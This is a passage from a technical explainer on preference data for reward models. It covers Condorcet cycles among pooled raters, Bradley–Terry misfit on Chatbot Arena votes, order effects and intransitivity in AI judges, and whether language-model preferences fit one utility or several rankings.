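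This extra information makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the behaviour they require can have a convex loss when there are two or more qualities, so training may stop at a solution that isn't the best. Developers also have to decide in advance how many qualities there are. The fitted utilities narrow the options to those that no other option beats on every quality, but they don't determine which of these to choose.

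### Close differences and hidden ones

Bradley–Terry equates the log-odds of a choice with the reward gap, so it treats every near-even split as a sign that the two rewards are nearly equal. Xing points out that a comparison can be hard either because the responses are close in value or because an important difference is hard to see. Raters might split evenly between a correct answer and a fluent one with a subtle but dangerous error, although they would strongly prefer the correct answer if they noticed the error.

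Xing's attention model multiplies the true gap between two responses by an attention factor to get the log-odds that the better one wins. A gap of 4 with a factor of 0.05 and a gap of 0.2 with a factor of 1 both give log-odds of 0.2, so the better response wins 55% of the time in either case. More labels for the same pair would measure the 55% more precisely without separating the two cases. Even if the attention factor is known, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which response is better.

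Uneven attention can also put responses in the wrong order. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but raters notice the difference between B and C more easily than the larger difference between A and C. They pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. The majority is right on every pair, but if the three pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C 0, which ranks B above A.

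Xing suggests recording how long raters take to choose, and tests this on data from an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars. They had to pick the bar closer to a target angle, so the true gap in closeness between the bars was known. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, compared with 0.035 bits for response time.

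The same gap affected some people's choices much more than others', and the slope of the log-odds against the gap varied sixfold between people. People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. An extra second of looking was associated with about the same change in the log-odds as one step of the true gap, though people may also look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it.

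Response times therefore contain information that the labels lack, but only 0.035 bits per choice, and the bars had no hidden flaws. Raters who overlook a false claim in a response may take just as long as raters comparing two equally good responses. To test this, an experimenter could plant errors of known importance in some responses and compare response times with those for truly equal pairs. The experimenter could then point out the errors and ask again to see which even splits had hidden a preference.

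## Does pooling raters create cycles?

A developer who pools raters' votes may get cyclic labels even if each rater can rank every response, makes no mistakes and overlooks nothing. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. It was then largely forgotten until the economists Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow revived it around 1950 (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025, *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*).

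### Three groups with fixed rankings

Suppose a share a of the raters rank the sea responses A, B, C, as Ann does. A share b rank them B, C, A, as Ben does, and a share c rank them C, A, B, as Cem does. Everyone except Ben's group puts A above B, everyone except Cem's group puts B above C, and everyone except Ann's group puts C above A. If these are the only raters,

P(A ≻ B) = 1 − b, P(B ≻ C) = 1 − c, P(C ≻ A) = 1 − a.

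All three probabilities exceed one half exactly when each group makes up less than half of the raters. In the running example, the groups are equal and each probability is 2/3. Groups of very different sizes can also produce a cycle. For example, shares of 49%, 49% and 2% give majorities of 51%, 98% and 51%.

Raters who hold any of the other three rankings make this cycle less likely, because each agrees with only one of its three comparisons. Liu and colleagues drew the shares of all six rankings at random, with every division of the population equally likely, and found majority cycles in about 6% of cases.

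If the same raters judge every pair and each has transitive preferences, the triangle inequality limits how strong a pooled cycle can be. The probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A add up to at most 2, so the three majorities can't all exceed 2/3. This limit doesn't apply when different raters judge different pairs. If Ann judges only A and B, Ben only B and C, and Cem only C and A, their labels can form a cycle even though no two raters disagree about any pair.

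Pooled probabilities also don't show which raters hold which preferences. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the probability of A ≻ B is the share of people whose ranking puts A above B, and very different populations can have the same probabilities. If half the raters rank the responses A, B, C and half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. But A is the favourite of half the raters in the first population and of nobody in the second.

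### One person with three criteria

In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May applied Condorcet's arithmetic to a single person, treating the person's criteria as voters. He asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. Partner x was very intelligent, plain and well off; y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor; and z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. On two of the three criteria, x beat y, y beat z, and z beat x.

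Seventeen students preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, and nobody gave the reverse cycle. These may not all have been stable preferences. If the students had chosen independently on each pair, at the same rates as the whole group, about 19 would have given that cycle and about one the reverse.

The class as a whole also had a majority cycle, choosing x over y by 39 to 23, y over z by 57 to 5, and z over x by 33 to 29. Without the 17 cyclic students, the majorities would have been transitive, with y first, x second and z last. A majority cycle can therefore depend on individuals whose own answers are cyclic, although pooling individuals with transitive answers can also produce one.

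Someone who always chooses the option that is better on at least two of three criteria can give the same cyclic answers every time, so a population of such people can exceed the 2/3 limit.

### Any pattern of majorities is possible

David McGarvey proved in 1953 that transitive voters can produce any pattern of majorities. For each pair in which A should beat B, his proof adds two voters. One ranks A first, B second and the remaining options in some order. The other ranks the remaining options in the reverse order, followed by A and then B. Both prefer A to B, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Repeating this for every pair gives each intended winner a majority of two votes.

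For the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, the construction uses six voters, two with each of Ann's, Ben's and Cem's rankings. With n options it needs up to n(n − 1) voters. For ten responses, that is 90 voters, and each majority is only 46 to 44. The theorem therefore covers the direction of the majorities but not their size, and it doesn't show how often real voters have such rankings.

### How likely is a cycle among random rankings?

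The classical calculations assume that each voter independently picks one of the possible rankings, all equally likely. Economists call this assumption impartial culture.

Three voters ranking three options can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle consists of three comparisons, and each needs at least two votes, so a cycle needs at least six votes in total. A ranking can agree with at most two of the comparisons, so every voter must agree with exactly two, and each must reject a different one. Only Ann's, Ben's and Cem's rankings do this. Three voters can hold these rankings in six ways, and another six ways produce the reverse cycle, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or 1/18.

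With very many voters, the probability rises to about 8.8%. If the three majorities were independent coin flips, it would be 25%. They aren't independent, because a voter who agrees that A ≻ B and B ≻ C can't also agree that C ≻ A. This gives each two of the three vote margins a correlation of −1/3, and the formula for three correlated normal variables gives

1/4 − (3 / 2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088.

More responses give more chances for a cycle. Nine responses contain 84 triples, so about seven of them would be cyclic on average. Liu and colleagues prove that with at least three raters and n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

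1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability of avoiding every cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows.

For three raters, we can see why by dividing 30 responses into ten separate triples. Under impartial culture, the orderings of different triples are independent, so the chance that none of the ten is cyclic is (17/18)^10, or about 56%. With 300 responses it is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. The true chance of avoiding a cycle is lower, because this calculation ignores all the other triples that could be formed from the same responses.

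A cycle somewhere in the set doesn't prevent one response from beating all the others. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. The chance that such a Condorcet winner exists also falls as responses are added, though more slowly. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) determines how fast it falls for an odd number of voters under impartial culture. With three voters, the chance is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses.

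### Does the theorem apply to real raters?

Liu and colleagues also prove their theorem for rankings drawn from the Luce model, which need not be uniformly random. In this model, each response has a positive weight. A rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then ranks the remaining responses by repeating the process. The theorem requires raters to draw their rankings independently, and the weights to stay between fixed positive bounds however many responses there are. The constants depend on those bounds and on the number of raters.

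This model has no cycles in the population as a whole. If A has weight λ_A and B has weight λ_B, the probability that a rater puts A above B is

λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r(A) = ln λ_A, so a scalar reward fits the population's probabilities exactly. Cycles arise because the theorem is about majorities in a limited group of raters, who may by chance favour the response that most of the population likes less. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, cycles become rarer as raters are added and eventually disappear.

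Large differences in quality make cycles very rare. Suppose A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, so that A beats B two times in three and B beats C equally often. Three raters then produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% when the weights are equal. Increasing the number of raters to 101 reduces the 2.5% to less than one in a million. If the weights are 100, 10 and 1, three raters produce a cycle only about seven times in 100,000. A set of responses that includes both correct explanations and gibberish might satisfy the theorem's bounds, but the constant c₂ could be so small that the result has little practical significance.

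The 8.8% figure has a similar explanation. Under impartial culture, the population splits evenly on every pair, so the majorities in a sample come from chance, and larger samples tend to have smaller margins as a share of the votes. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman showed in 2003 that, with three options and very many voters, any departure from impartial culture makes cycles less likely unless the population's own majorities are cyclic.

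That exception matters because people's opinions do fall into groups. If the population consists of equal numbers of Anns, Bens and Cems, adding raters makes the cycle more certain. The Luce model can't represent such a population, so we can't use the theorem to estimate how common they are.

Correlated opinions can also rule out cycles. Suppose A is a short answer, B is medium and C is long, and raters differ only in their ideal length. If each rater likes answers less as they get longer or shorter than that ideal, nobody ranks B last. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A requires one majority to rank A above B and another to rank C above A. Any two majorities of the same raters share at least one person, who would have to rank the answers C, A, B. The reverse cycle requires majorities for C ≻ B and A ≻ C, and anyone in both would also have to rank B last,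 so neither cycle can occur.

In the running example, Ann ranks C last, Ben ranks A last and Cem ranks B last, so no ordering of the responses makes the preferences single-peaked. Raters who care about several qualities can easily disagree in this way. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) reports simulations by Brandt and Seedig in which 15 voters had preferences based on positions in a space, a common model in political science. The probability of a Condorcet winner was 98% with three options but only 59% with 50.

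### Cycles in elections and surveys

Barbaro and Kurella looked for cycles in surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. About 1,700 people per election rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers turned each person's ratings into a ranking, with ties where ratings were equal. These rankings are transitive by construction, so any cycle must come from pooling them.

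No cycle prevented a winner in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. A cycle did prevent one in 1 of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, but it disappeared when the researchers reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Some cycles occurred among parties below the winner, but only 5 of the 8,099 triples across all the elections (0.06%) were cyclic, compared with about 700 expected under impartial culture.

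Political opinions are far from uniformly random. The distance between a person and a party on a left–right scale strongly predicted how that person rated the party. In the Dutch election of 2017, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over three leading parties, and fewer than 20% ranked the centrist party D66 last. Two of the majorities among these parties were very narrow (376 to 368 and 342 to 327), yet cycles were unlikely when the researchers resampled the respondents. Reversing both majorities would have taken many more people with one particular ranking, which only about 5% of respondents held.

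Real ballots give a similar picture. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined elections in which voters ranked the candidates.

| Elections | Number | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 536 |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 1,056 |
| Australia | 328 | 328 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

Both American exceptions were cycles. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In a Minneapolis council election with about 10,000 voters, the three margins were 225, 73 and 15 votes.

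The online polls are closer to preference data in size, since those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 voters and nine options. The 26% without one did not necessarily have cycles, because two leading options may tie in a small poll. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) counts some ties of this kind separately. In its collection, 86% of elections had an option that beat every other, and another 8% had one that was unbeaten but tied with at least one rival. Among rankings of cities, the figures were only 37% and 28%, so the share without a winner depends heavily on what people are ranking.

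Pooled preferences between language-model responses may be cyclic more often than those between political parties, because tastes in accuracy, charm and brevity don't fall along a single scale, or less often, because raters often agree that one answer is wrong. The crowdworkers in Hui and Berberich's study shared a criterion, relevance to a search query, and their pooled forced choices between web pages were cyclic in 4% of triples. This is far above the rate in the election surveys, but most pairs had only a few judges, and different workers judged different pairs.

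### The test on Chatbot Arena votes

The most direct evidence on language models comes from Xing's test of Chatbot Arena votes. No set of Bradley–Terry scores for the 32 models fit the votes on 74 pairs, even allowing for chance, though the misfit was small.

For each pair, Xing estimated the log-odds from the share of wins, adding half a win to each side so that a one-sided record wouldn't give an infinite value. Scores for 32 models have only 31 independent differences, so they can't match 74 arbitrary log-odds. The log-odds can depart from every possible set of scores in 43 independent ways, each a nonzero sum of log-odds around a loop.

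Xing then found the scores whose differences came closest to the log-odds, weighting each pair by its number of votes. The cyclic share is what these differences leave unexplained. It was 4.2% for the Arena votes and would be 100% in the running example, where the best-fitting scores are all equal.

In Xing's simulations, noise alone produced an average share of 2.5%, and the share exceeded 3.5% in only one simulation in twenty. A likelihood-ratio test rejected the scores about as firmly (p = 0.007).

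The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote, compared with 0.082 bits in the running example. Noise accounts for part of the 0.0034 bits, and Xing's rough correction reduces the loss to 0.0013 bits, about what we would expect if the predicted win rates were typically wrong by two percentage points.

The result held when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100. It was no longer significant when Xing both counted ties as half a win for each side and included pairs with few votes. A loop sum can be nonzero without a majority cycle, so the ranking of the models could still be entirely transitive.

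Similarity between models may explain some of the misfit. The triangles with the largest loop sums in Xing's data included closely related versions of the same model, although Xing attached no significance to this. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predicted, and votes between different models from one company were 1.12 times as decisive. When two answers are nearly the same, people can focus on the few details that differ, as they can with the accurate explanation A and its misspelled copy A′. Correcting for similarity barely changed the order of the leaderboard, which suggests that similarity distorts the predicted odds more than the ranking.

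In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) found that the misfit grew with the number of models. They repeatedly split the Arena votes at random, fitted scores to one half and checked them against the other. About 10% of the splits showed a significant misfit for small groups of models, compared with about 60% for 21 models. Because they kept track of which answer appeared first, a tendency to favour the first answer would also count as misfit, even without a cycle.

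### From models to responses

A reward model scores individual responses, but comparisons between whole language models are a poor guide to whether preferences between responses are cyclic. One language model may beat another on poems and lose to it on code, so votes pooled over prompts can form a cycle among models even if raters agree on a ranking of the responses to every prompt. Pooling can also hide cycles, since a cycle on one prompt may cancel out a reverse cycle on another.

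No published test appears to have collected enough votes on several responses to the same prompt to show whether pooling raters creates cycles. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that in reward-model data, each pair of responses is compared only once. The majority choice for a pair is therefore a single rater's choice. In MT-Bench, the 1,689 human votes on first-turn answers that *OSCAR* (2026) uses average only about 1.4 per pair of responses.

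A failure to find cycles in such sparse data would be only weak evidence that there are none. Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that standard tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so they may find no violation because there are too few votes. Toyoda's test instead assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails and checks whether the votes are strong enough evidence to reject that assumption. It finds the intransitive set of probabilities that best fits the votes and compares its fit with that of the observed frequencies. If twice the difference in log-likelihood exceeds 4.23, the test rejects the assumption at the 5% level in favor of transitive majorities.

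A developer can use this to estimate how much data a response-level study would need. If the votes follow a ranking and split 60–40 on every pair, the statistic passes 4.23 at about 105 votes per pair. With 55–45 splits, it takes about 420. Five responses make ten pairs, so even with 60–40 splits, a study would need more than a thousand votes on a single prompt. The test also assumes that votes are independent, so each rater should judge only one pair. The developer should assign raters to pairs at random to avoid creating a cycle like the one in which Ann, Ben and Cem each judge a different pair.

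## Do AI judges give coherent preferences?

Collecting a thousand votes on one prompt is expensive with people but cheap with an AI judge, a language model that reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Developers now get much of their preference data this way. Unlike a scalar reward model, an AI judge takes both responses as input together, so its verdicts can violate any of the formal properties, including asymmetry.

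### How the order of presentation can create a cycle

AI judges often contradict themselves when the order of two responses is swapped, for example by picking whichever response comes first. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, compare the responses of three models of similar quality to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a common test of instruction following. For each pair of models, swapping the order reversed the verdict on about 40% of prompts. At least one of the three verdicts reversed on 73% of prompts. With the older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, at least one reversed on more than 96%.

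The order in which responses are shown can create a cycle even if the judge has a fixed score for every response. Suppose a judge scores A, B and C at 5, 6 and 7, adds 1.5 points to whichever response comes first, and picks the higher total. It picks A over B when A comes first and B over C when B comes first, but it picks C over A in either order.

| Order shown | Totals | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
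| A, then B | 6.5 and 6 | A ≻ B |
| B, then C | 7.5 and 7 | B ≻ C |
| A, then C | 6.5 and 7 | C ≻ A |

The verdicts form a cycle, even though the scores rank C above B and B above A. If the developer randomizes the order within each pair, this judge produces a cycle a quarter of the time, the same rate as deciding each verdict by coin flip.

A judge that always picks the first response produces no cycles if the developer shows every pair in the order of one fixed list. Its verdicts then reproduce that order, so a lack of cycles is not evidence that presentation order has no effect on them.

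The usual remedy is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders and average the verdicts. This removes the cycle in the example, but the ties are not transitive, because A ties with B and B ties with C, while C still beats A. The 1.5-point bonus has the same effect as a just-noticeable difference, since the judge gives the same verdict in both orders only when the scores differ by more than 1.5. A developer who discards every verdict that reverses when the order changes will get no cycles from this judge, but will also learn nothing about small differences in quality.

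### Violations per prompt

Xu and colleagues recorded the probability the judge gave each response and averaged it over both orders, with two calls per order. They counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the judge's preferences among three models' responses were intransitive. Each row uses one set of three models, A, B and C, ordered from best to worst. The "cycles only" columns drop the tie band, so almost every pair has a winner.

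| Quality of the models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A far above B, B far above C | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| A far above B, B close to C | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| A close to B, B far above C | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| All three close | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were least transitive when the models it judged were similar in quality. The same pattern appeared in an analysis of every set of three among 20 models. Most of GPT-4-Turbo's violations of transitivity involved ties, as we would expect if averaging turns order effects into ties.

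GPT-3.5-Turbo had many more violations with ties but no more cycles overall. Its verdicts depended so heavily on the order of the responses that most averages were close to one half. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as one toward longer responses, pushed these averages above or below one half. Such a bias ranks responses consistently, so the judge's low rate of cycles is not evidence of good judgment.

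Order effects also account for most of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles. In the set of three similar models, 22 of the 23 cycles occurred on the 588 prompts where at least one verdict reversed when the response order was swapped, and one occurred on the other 217 prompts. Across the four sets, averaging over both orders gave 17% to 44% fewer violations than showing each pair in a single random order.

Asking GPT-4-Turbo to write out its reasoning first reduced reversals from about 40% of pairs to about 29%, but raised the number of cycles from 23 to 47. Xu and colleagues think that reasoning may bring out criteria that are not themselves transitive. The way they measured preferences may also have contributed to the rise in cycles. A judge that answers at once can give both responses a substantial probability, so two opposite verdicts may still favor one response on average. After writing out its reasoning,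 a judge probably gives nearly all the probability to one response. Two opposite verdicts then average almost exactly one half, and a tiny difference decides the winner.

When the researchers averaged the judge's preferences over all prompts, the cycles disappeared. No three of the 20 models formed a majority cycle, though one did appear when the researchers called the judge only once per comparison, in a random order. The win rates still didn't fit a single score per model. With such scores, the models would rank in the same order by win rate against any opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank against all 20 opponents, although sampling noise can also reorder models of nearly equal quality.

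### Violations per triple

Jahan and colleagues had three AI judges compare answers to questions that need a detailed explanation. They asked each judge about each pair three times and took the majority verdict. GPT-4o's verdicts formed a cycle in 4.7% of triples of answers to the same question, compared with 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

These rates leave out triples that the researchers considered untestable. For example, if a judge prefers B to both A and C, no verdict on A and C can complete a cycle. Leaving such triples out raises the rate of cycles. If a judge chose by coin flip, a quarter of all triples would be cyclic. Dropping the triples in which B wins both comparisons would raise that to a third, and also dropping those in which B loses both would raise it to half. All three judges therefore did much better than chance, by a wider margin than a comparison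 with 25% would suggest.

Jahan and colleagues also swapped the order of the answers. Agreement with human preferences fell by about two percentage points for Gemini and Llama and rose by half a point for GPT-4o. These changes may greatly understate the order effects, because a judge can reverse many verdicts and still agree with people equally often if as many verdicts become correct as become wrong.

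Xu and colleagues report rates per prompt, which are not comparable with these rates per triple. Each of their rates covers one triple per prompt, chosen by which models wrote the responses, and excludes none of those triples. The difference would be larger in a study that counted prompts with at least one cycle among many responses. Five responses contain ten triples, so if 3% of triples were cyclic, up to 30% of prompts could contain a cycle.

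In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small models (with 7 or 8 billion parameters) decide which of two homeless households should get housing first, or which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. They then measured the share of all triples that were cyclic. Llama gave the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen gave the most on three of them, but its final rankings agreed best between repeated runs, each of which used fresh comparisons. A judge can therefore be repeatable without being transitive, and if it gives the same cyclic verdicts every time, repeating the questions will not reveal the problem.

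The share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the lists grew from a tenth of their full length. Pokharel and colleagues shortened the lists by removing people at random, so a random triple from a shortened list is also a random triple from the full list. The expected share would therefore be constant for any judge, including one that followed a Bradley–Terry model exactly. They contrast their result with a Bradley–Terry model in which neighbouring items are always the same distance apart. Longer lists in that model contain more pairs that are far apart and easy to judge, so the share of cycles falls roughly in proportion to 1/n² for n items. Removing people at random doesn't keep the distance between neighbours fixed, so this prediction doesn't apply to the shortened lists.

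### Passing a test without having preferences

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles from human experiments, including Tversky's. They used five sets of five gambles, each written in six formats. Each model chose 20 times between every pair, ten times in each order.

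For each model, set and format, the researchers tested whether the choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, and whether a mixture of rankings could have produced them. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from models that Meta had tuned for chat or for following instructions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the prizes had dollar signs and the probabilities were written as percentages, so a trivial change of format may affect whether a judge appears transitive.

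These are counts of failed tests, so 11 in 600 doesn't mean that 1.8% of triples were cyclic. Passing the tests is also weaker evidence of coherent preferences than it seems, because a model that always picked the first gamble would pass. It would choose each gamble ten times out of 20 against every other, so the probabilities around any loop of three would add up to 1.5, in the middle of the range from 1 to 2 that a mixture of rankings allows.

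With five gambles, only about 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities fit a mixture of transitive rankings. This model's data would easily fit one, so the Bayes factor would favour the mixture by nearly 20 to 1, even though the model has no preferences between the gambles. Song and colleagues found that the mixture usually described their models' choices best, but for some models this may reflect order effects rather than transitive rankings.

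### One utility with noise

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues argue that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models get larger. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. By default, they used about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs and asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order.

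They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model. Each outcome A has an average utility μ(A) and its own amount of noise σ(A), and

P(A ≻ B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. To test the fit, the researchers used the fitted utilities to predict the more frequent choice in pairs they had held out. For GPT-4o, the predictions were right 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for simulated random answers. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

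Mazeika and colleagues report that cycles also became rarer as models grew, and occurred in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. However, their log probability of cycles for GPT-4o is −1.61, which is about 2.5% if the logarithm is base 10 and 20% if it is natural.

The researchers also trained a linear formula to estimate the average utility and noise of an outcome from a model's internal activations. The formula scored each outcome separately, as a scalar reward model does. Its estimates predicted the choices of small models little better than chance. For larger models, they were almost as accurate as the fitted utilities, which suggests that large models represent something like a score for each outcome.

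Models that are coherent on this task may not be coherent when judging responses. Many of the 500 outcomes differ enormously in value, but a developer usually needs to compare two plausible answers to the same question. Xu and colleagues found the most violations in comparisons of that kind. Also, if a model always picks the first option, averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent rather than inconsistent.

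### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue instead that one model's choices can come from several transitive rankings. Such a judge would resemble Dora from the running example, whose criterion changes between comparisons.

The study tested seven models that anyone can download. The newest were Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, both from 2026. The models did four tasks, each with 50 items: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which American city is larger, and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life. Each model judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

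Their test of a single ranking has four steps.

1. Rank the items by their average win rate against all the others.
2. For every triple in that order, A, B, C, check whether A beats C at least as often as A beats B and B beats C, as strong stochastic transitivity requires. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% and A beats C 65%, the shortfall is 0.15. If there is no violation, it is zero.
3. Average the shortfalls over all triples.
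4. Estimate how large this average would be by chance. The researchers fit a curve that converts the gap between two items' average win rates into a choice probability. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls. They then simulate 1,000 datasets from it and compare their shortfalls with the real one.

The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all combinations of model and task. The researchers repeated the test separately for each wording and order. Every result was significant at the 5% level, but the median excess over the eight conditions ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car. Average win rates only approximate the underlying scores, so the smallest excesses may not mean much.

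Testing each order separately doesn't rule out order effects, because within each order the item that came earlier in the researchers' list was always in the same position. The judge with scores of 5, 6 and 7 produced its cycle under this arrangement. The test that pools both orders is less vulnerable to order effects. If the item shown first always gets the same bonus, averaging the two orders gives a probability that still rises with the score gap, so strong transitivity holds. But that test also pools four wordings, and a model that ranked the items differently under each wording could fail it. A stricter control would use one wording and average over both orders.

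To model several rankings, Chawla and colleagues give each item up to five scores. For each comparison, the model picks ranking k with probability π_k and then chooses A over B with probability

α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B)).

Here r_k(A) is A's score in ranking k, and α_k is the chance that the choice is a coin toss. With one ranking and no coin tosses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers summarize the result as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 3 if three rankings share it equally.

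One ranking was enough in nine of the 28 combinations of model and task.

| Task | Models that needed only one ranking |
|---|---|
| Jokes | Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 3.6 35B |
| Runaway car | Gemma 4 31B |
| City populations | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 35B |
| Half-lives | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B |

In the other cases the effective number ranged from 1.6 to 4.9. The highest values are the least certain, because the method recovered up to four rankings well from simulated data but did worse with five. Four of the 28 fits also had convergence problems.

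A model with more scores always fits the same data at least as well, so the researchers also held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted those choices from the rest. The mixture matched or beat the models with one ranking in most cases. It improved predictions most on the runaway car and half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations.

The rankings may reflect conflicting beliefs rather than different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, seems to have had two conflicting beliefs about Denver, the 19th largest American city. It placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings, which had a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main one. Triples that included Denver violated strong transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all triples. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the choices look as if they came from several rankings, not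 that a model contains separate sets of preferences.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Chawla and colleagues' test can rule out a single utility only if the noise is the same for every item. Mazeika and colleagues' model lets the noise vary between items, so it can violate strong transitivity. Suppose A has an average utility of 1 with a standard deviation of 2, while B and C have averages of 0.5 and 0 with standard deviations of only 0.25. Then A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 69% of the time. A single noisy utility could therefore account for some of the violations, for instance if Denver's utility is especially noisy.

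Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy score depends only on which option a model picks more often, so a model could score 100% and still violate strong transitivity on many triples. Utilities can therefore predict most of a model's choices without giving the right probabilities.

Majority cycles could distinguish the two explanations. If the noise is normally distributed, the option with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time, however much the noise varies, so majorities can't form a cycle, whereas a mixture of rankings can produce one. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. A single example among 19,600 triples could be chance. The researchers also compared their mixture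 only with Bradley–Terry, with and without coin tosses, and not with a utility model whose noise varies by item.

A mixture doesn't explain all the violations either. Gemma 4 31B's choices about the runaway car required only one ranking, but they still violated strong transitivity more than chance allows, with a median excess of 0.033. One ranking with coin tosses always satisfies strong transitivity, so these violations must have another cause. Some pairs may be harder to compare than others, as with Tversky and Russo's rectangles, or the order effects may vary from pair to pair.

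The newer models partly support the idea that coherence grows with scale. The excess was smaller for Gemma 4 31B than for Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks. From Qwen 2.5 14B to Qwen 3.6 35B, it fell on jokes and city populations but more than doubled on the runaway car, from 0.039 to 0.086. Reasoning before answering did not guarantee coherence, since OLMo 3 7B, a small model that reasons first, had the largest excess of all seven models on jokes, the runaway car and city populations.

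A coherent judge may still be a poor substitute for human raters. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to people's answers about the runaway car and found three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, put doctors and executives ahead of them. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the largest human one (correlation 0.68). A developer who replaced the people with this judge would get more consistent labels, but partly because the judge leaves out a view many of the people held.

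## What does a scalar reward model learn from cyclic data?

If no scores fit all the comparisons, training still ends normally and gives every response a reward. These rewards are the ones whose predicted probabilities come closest to the raters' choices, on average across the comparisons in the dataset. They therefore depend on which pairs the developers asked about as well as on what the raters prefer.

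### The closest fit

Suppose raters pick A over B with probability p, and the reward model predicts q. Averaged over many labels, the loss on this pair is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) = H(p) + D(p, q).

H(p) is the loss of a model that predicts p exactly. It depends only on the raters, so training can't reduce it. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probabilities,

D(p, q) = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)),

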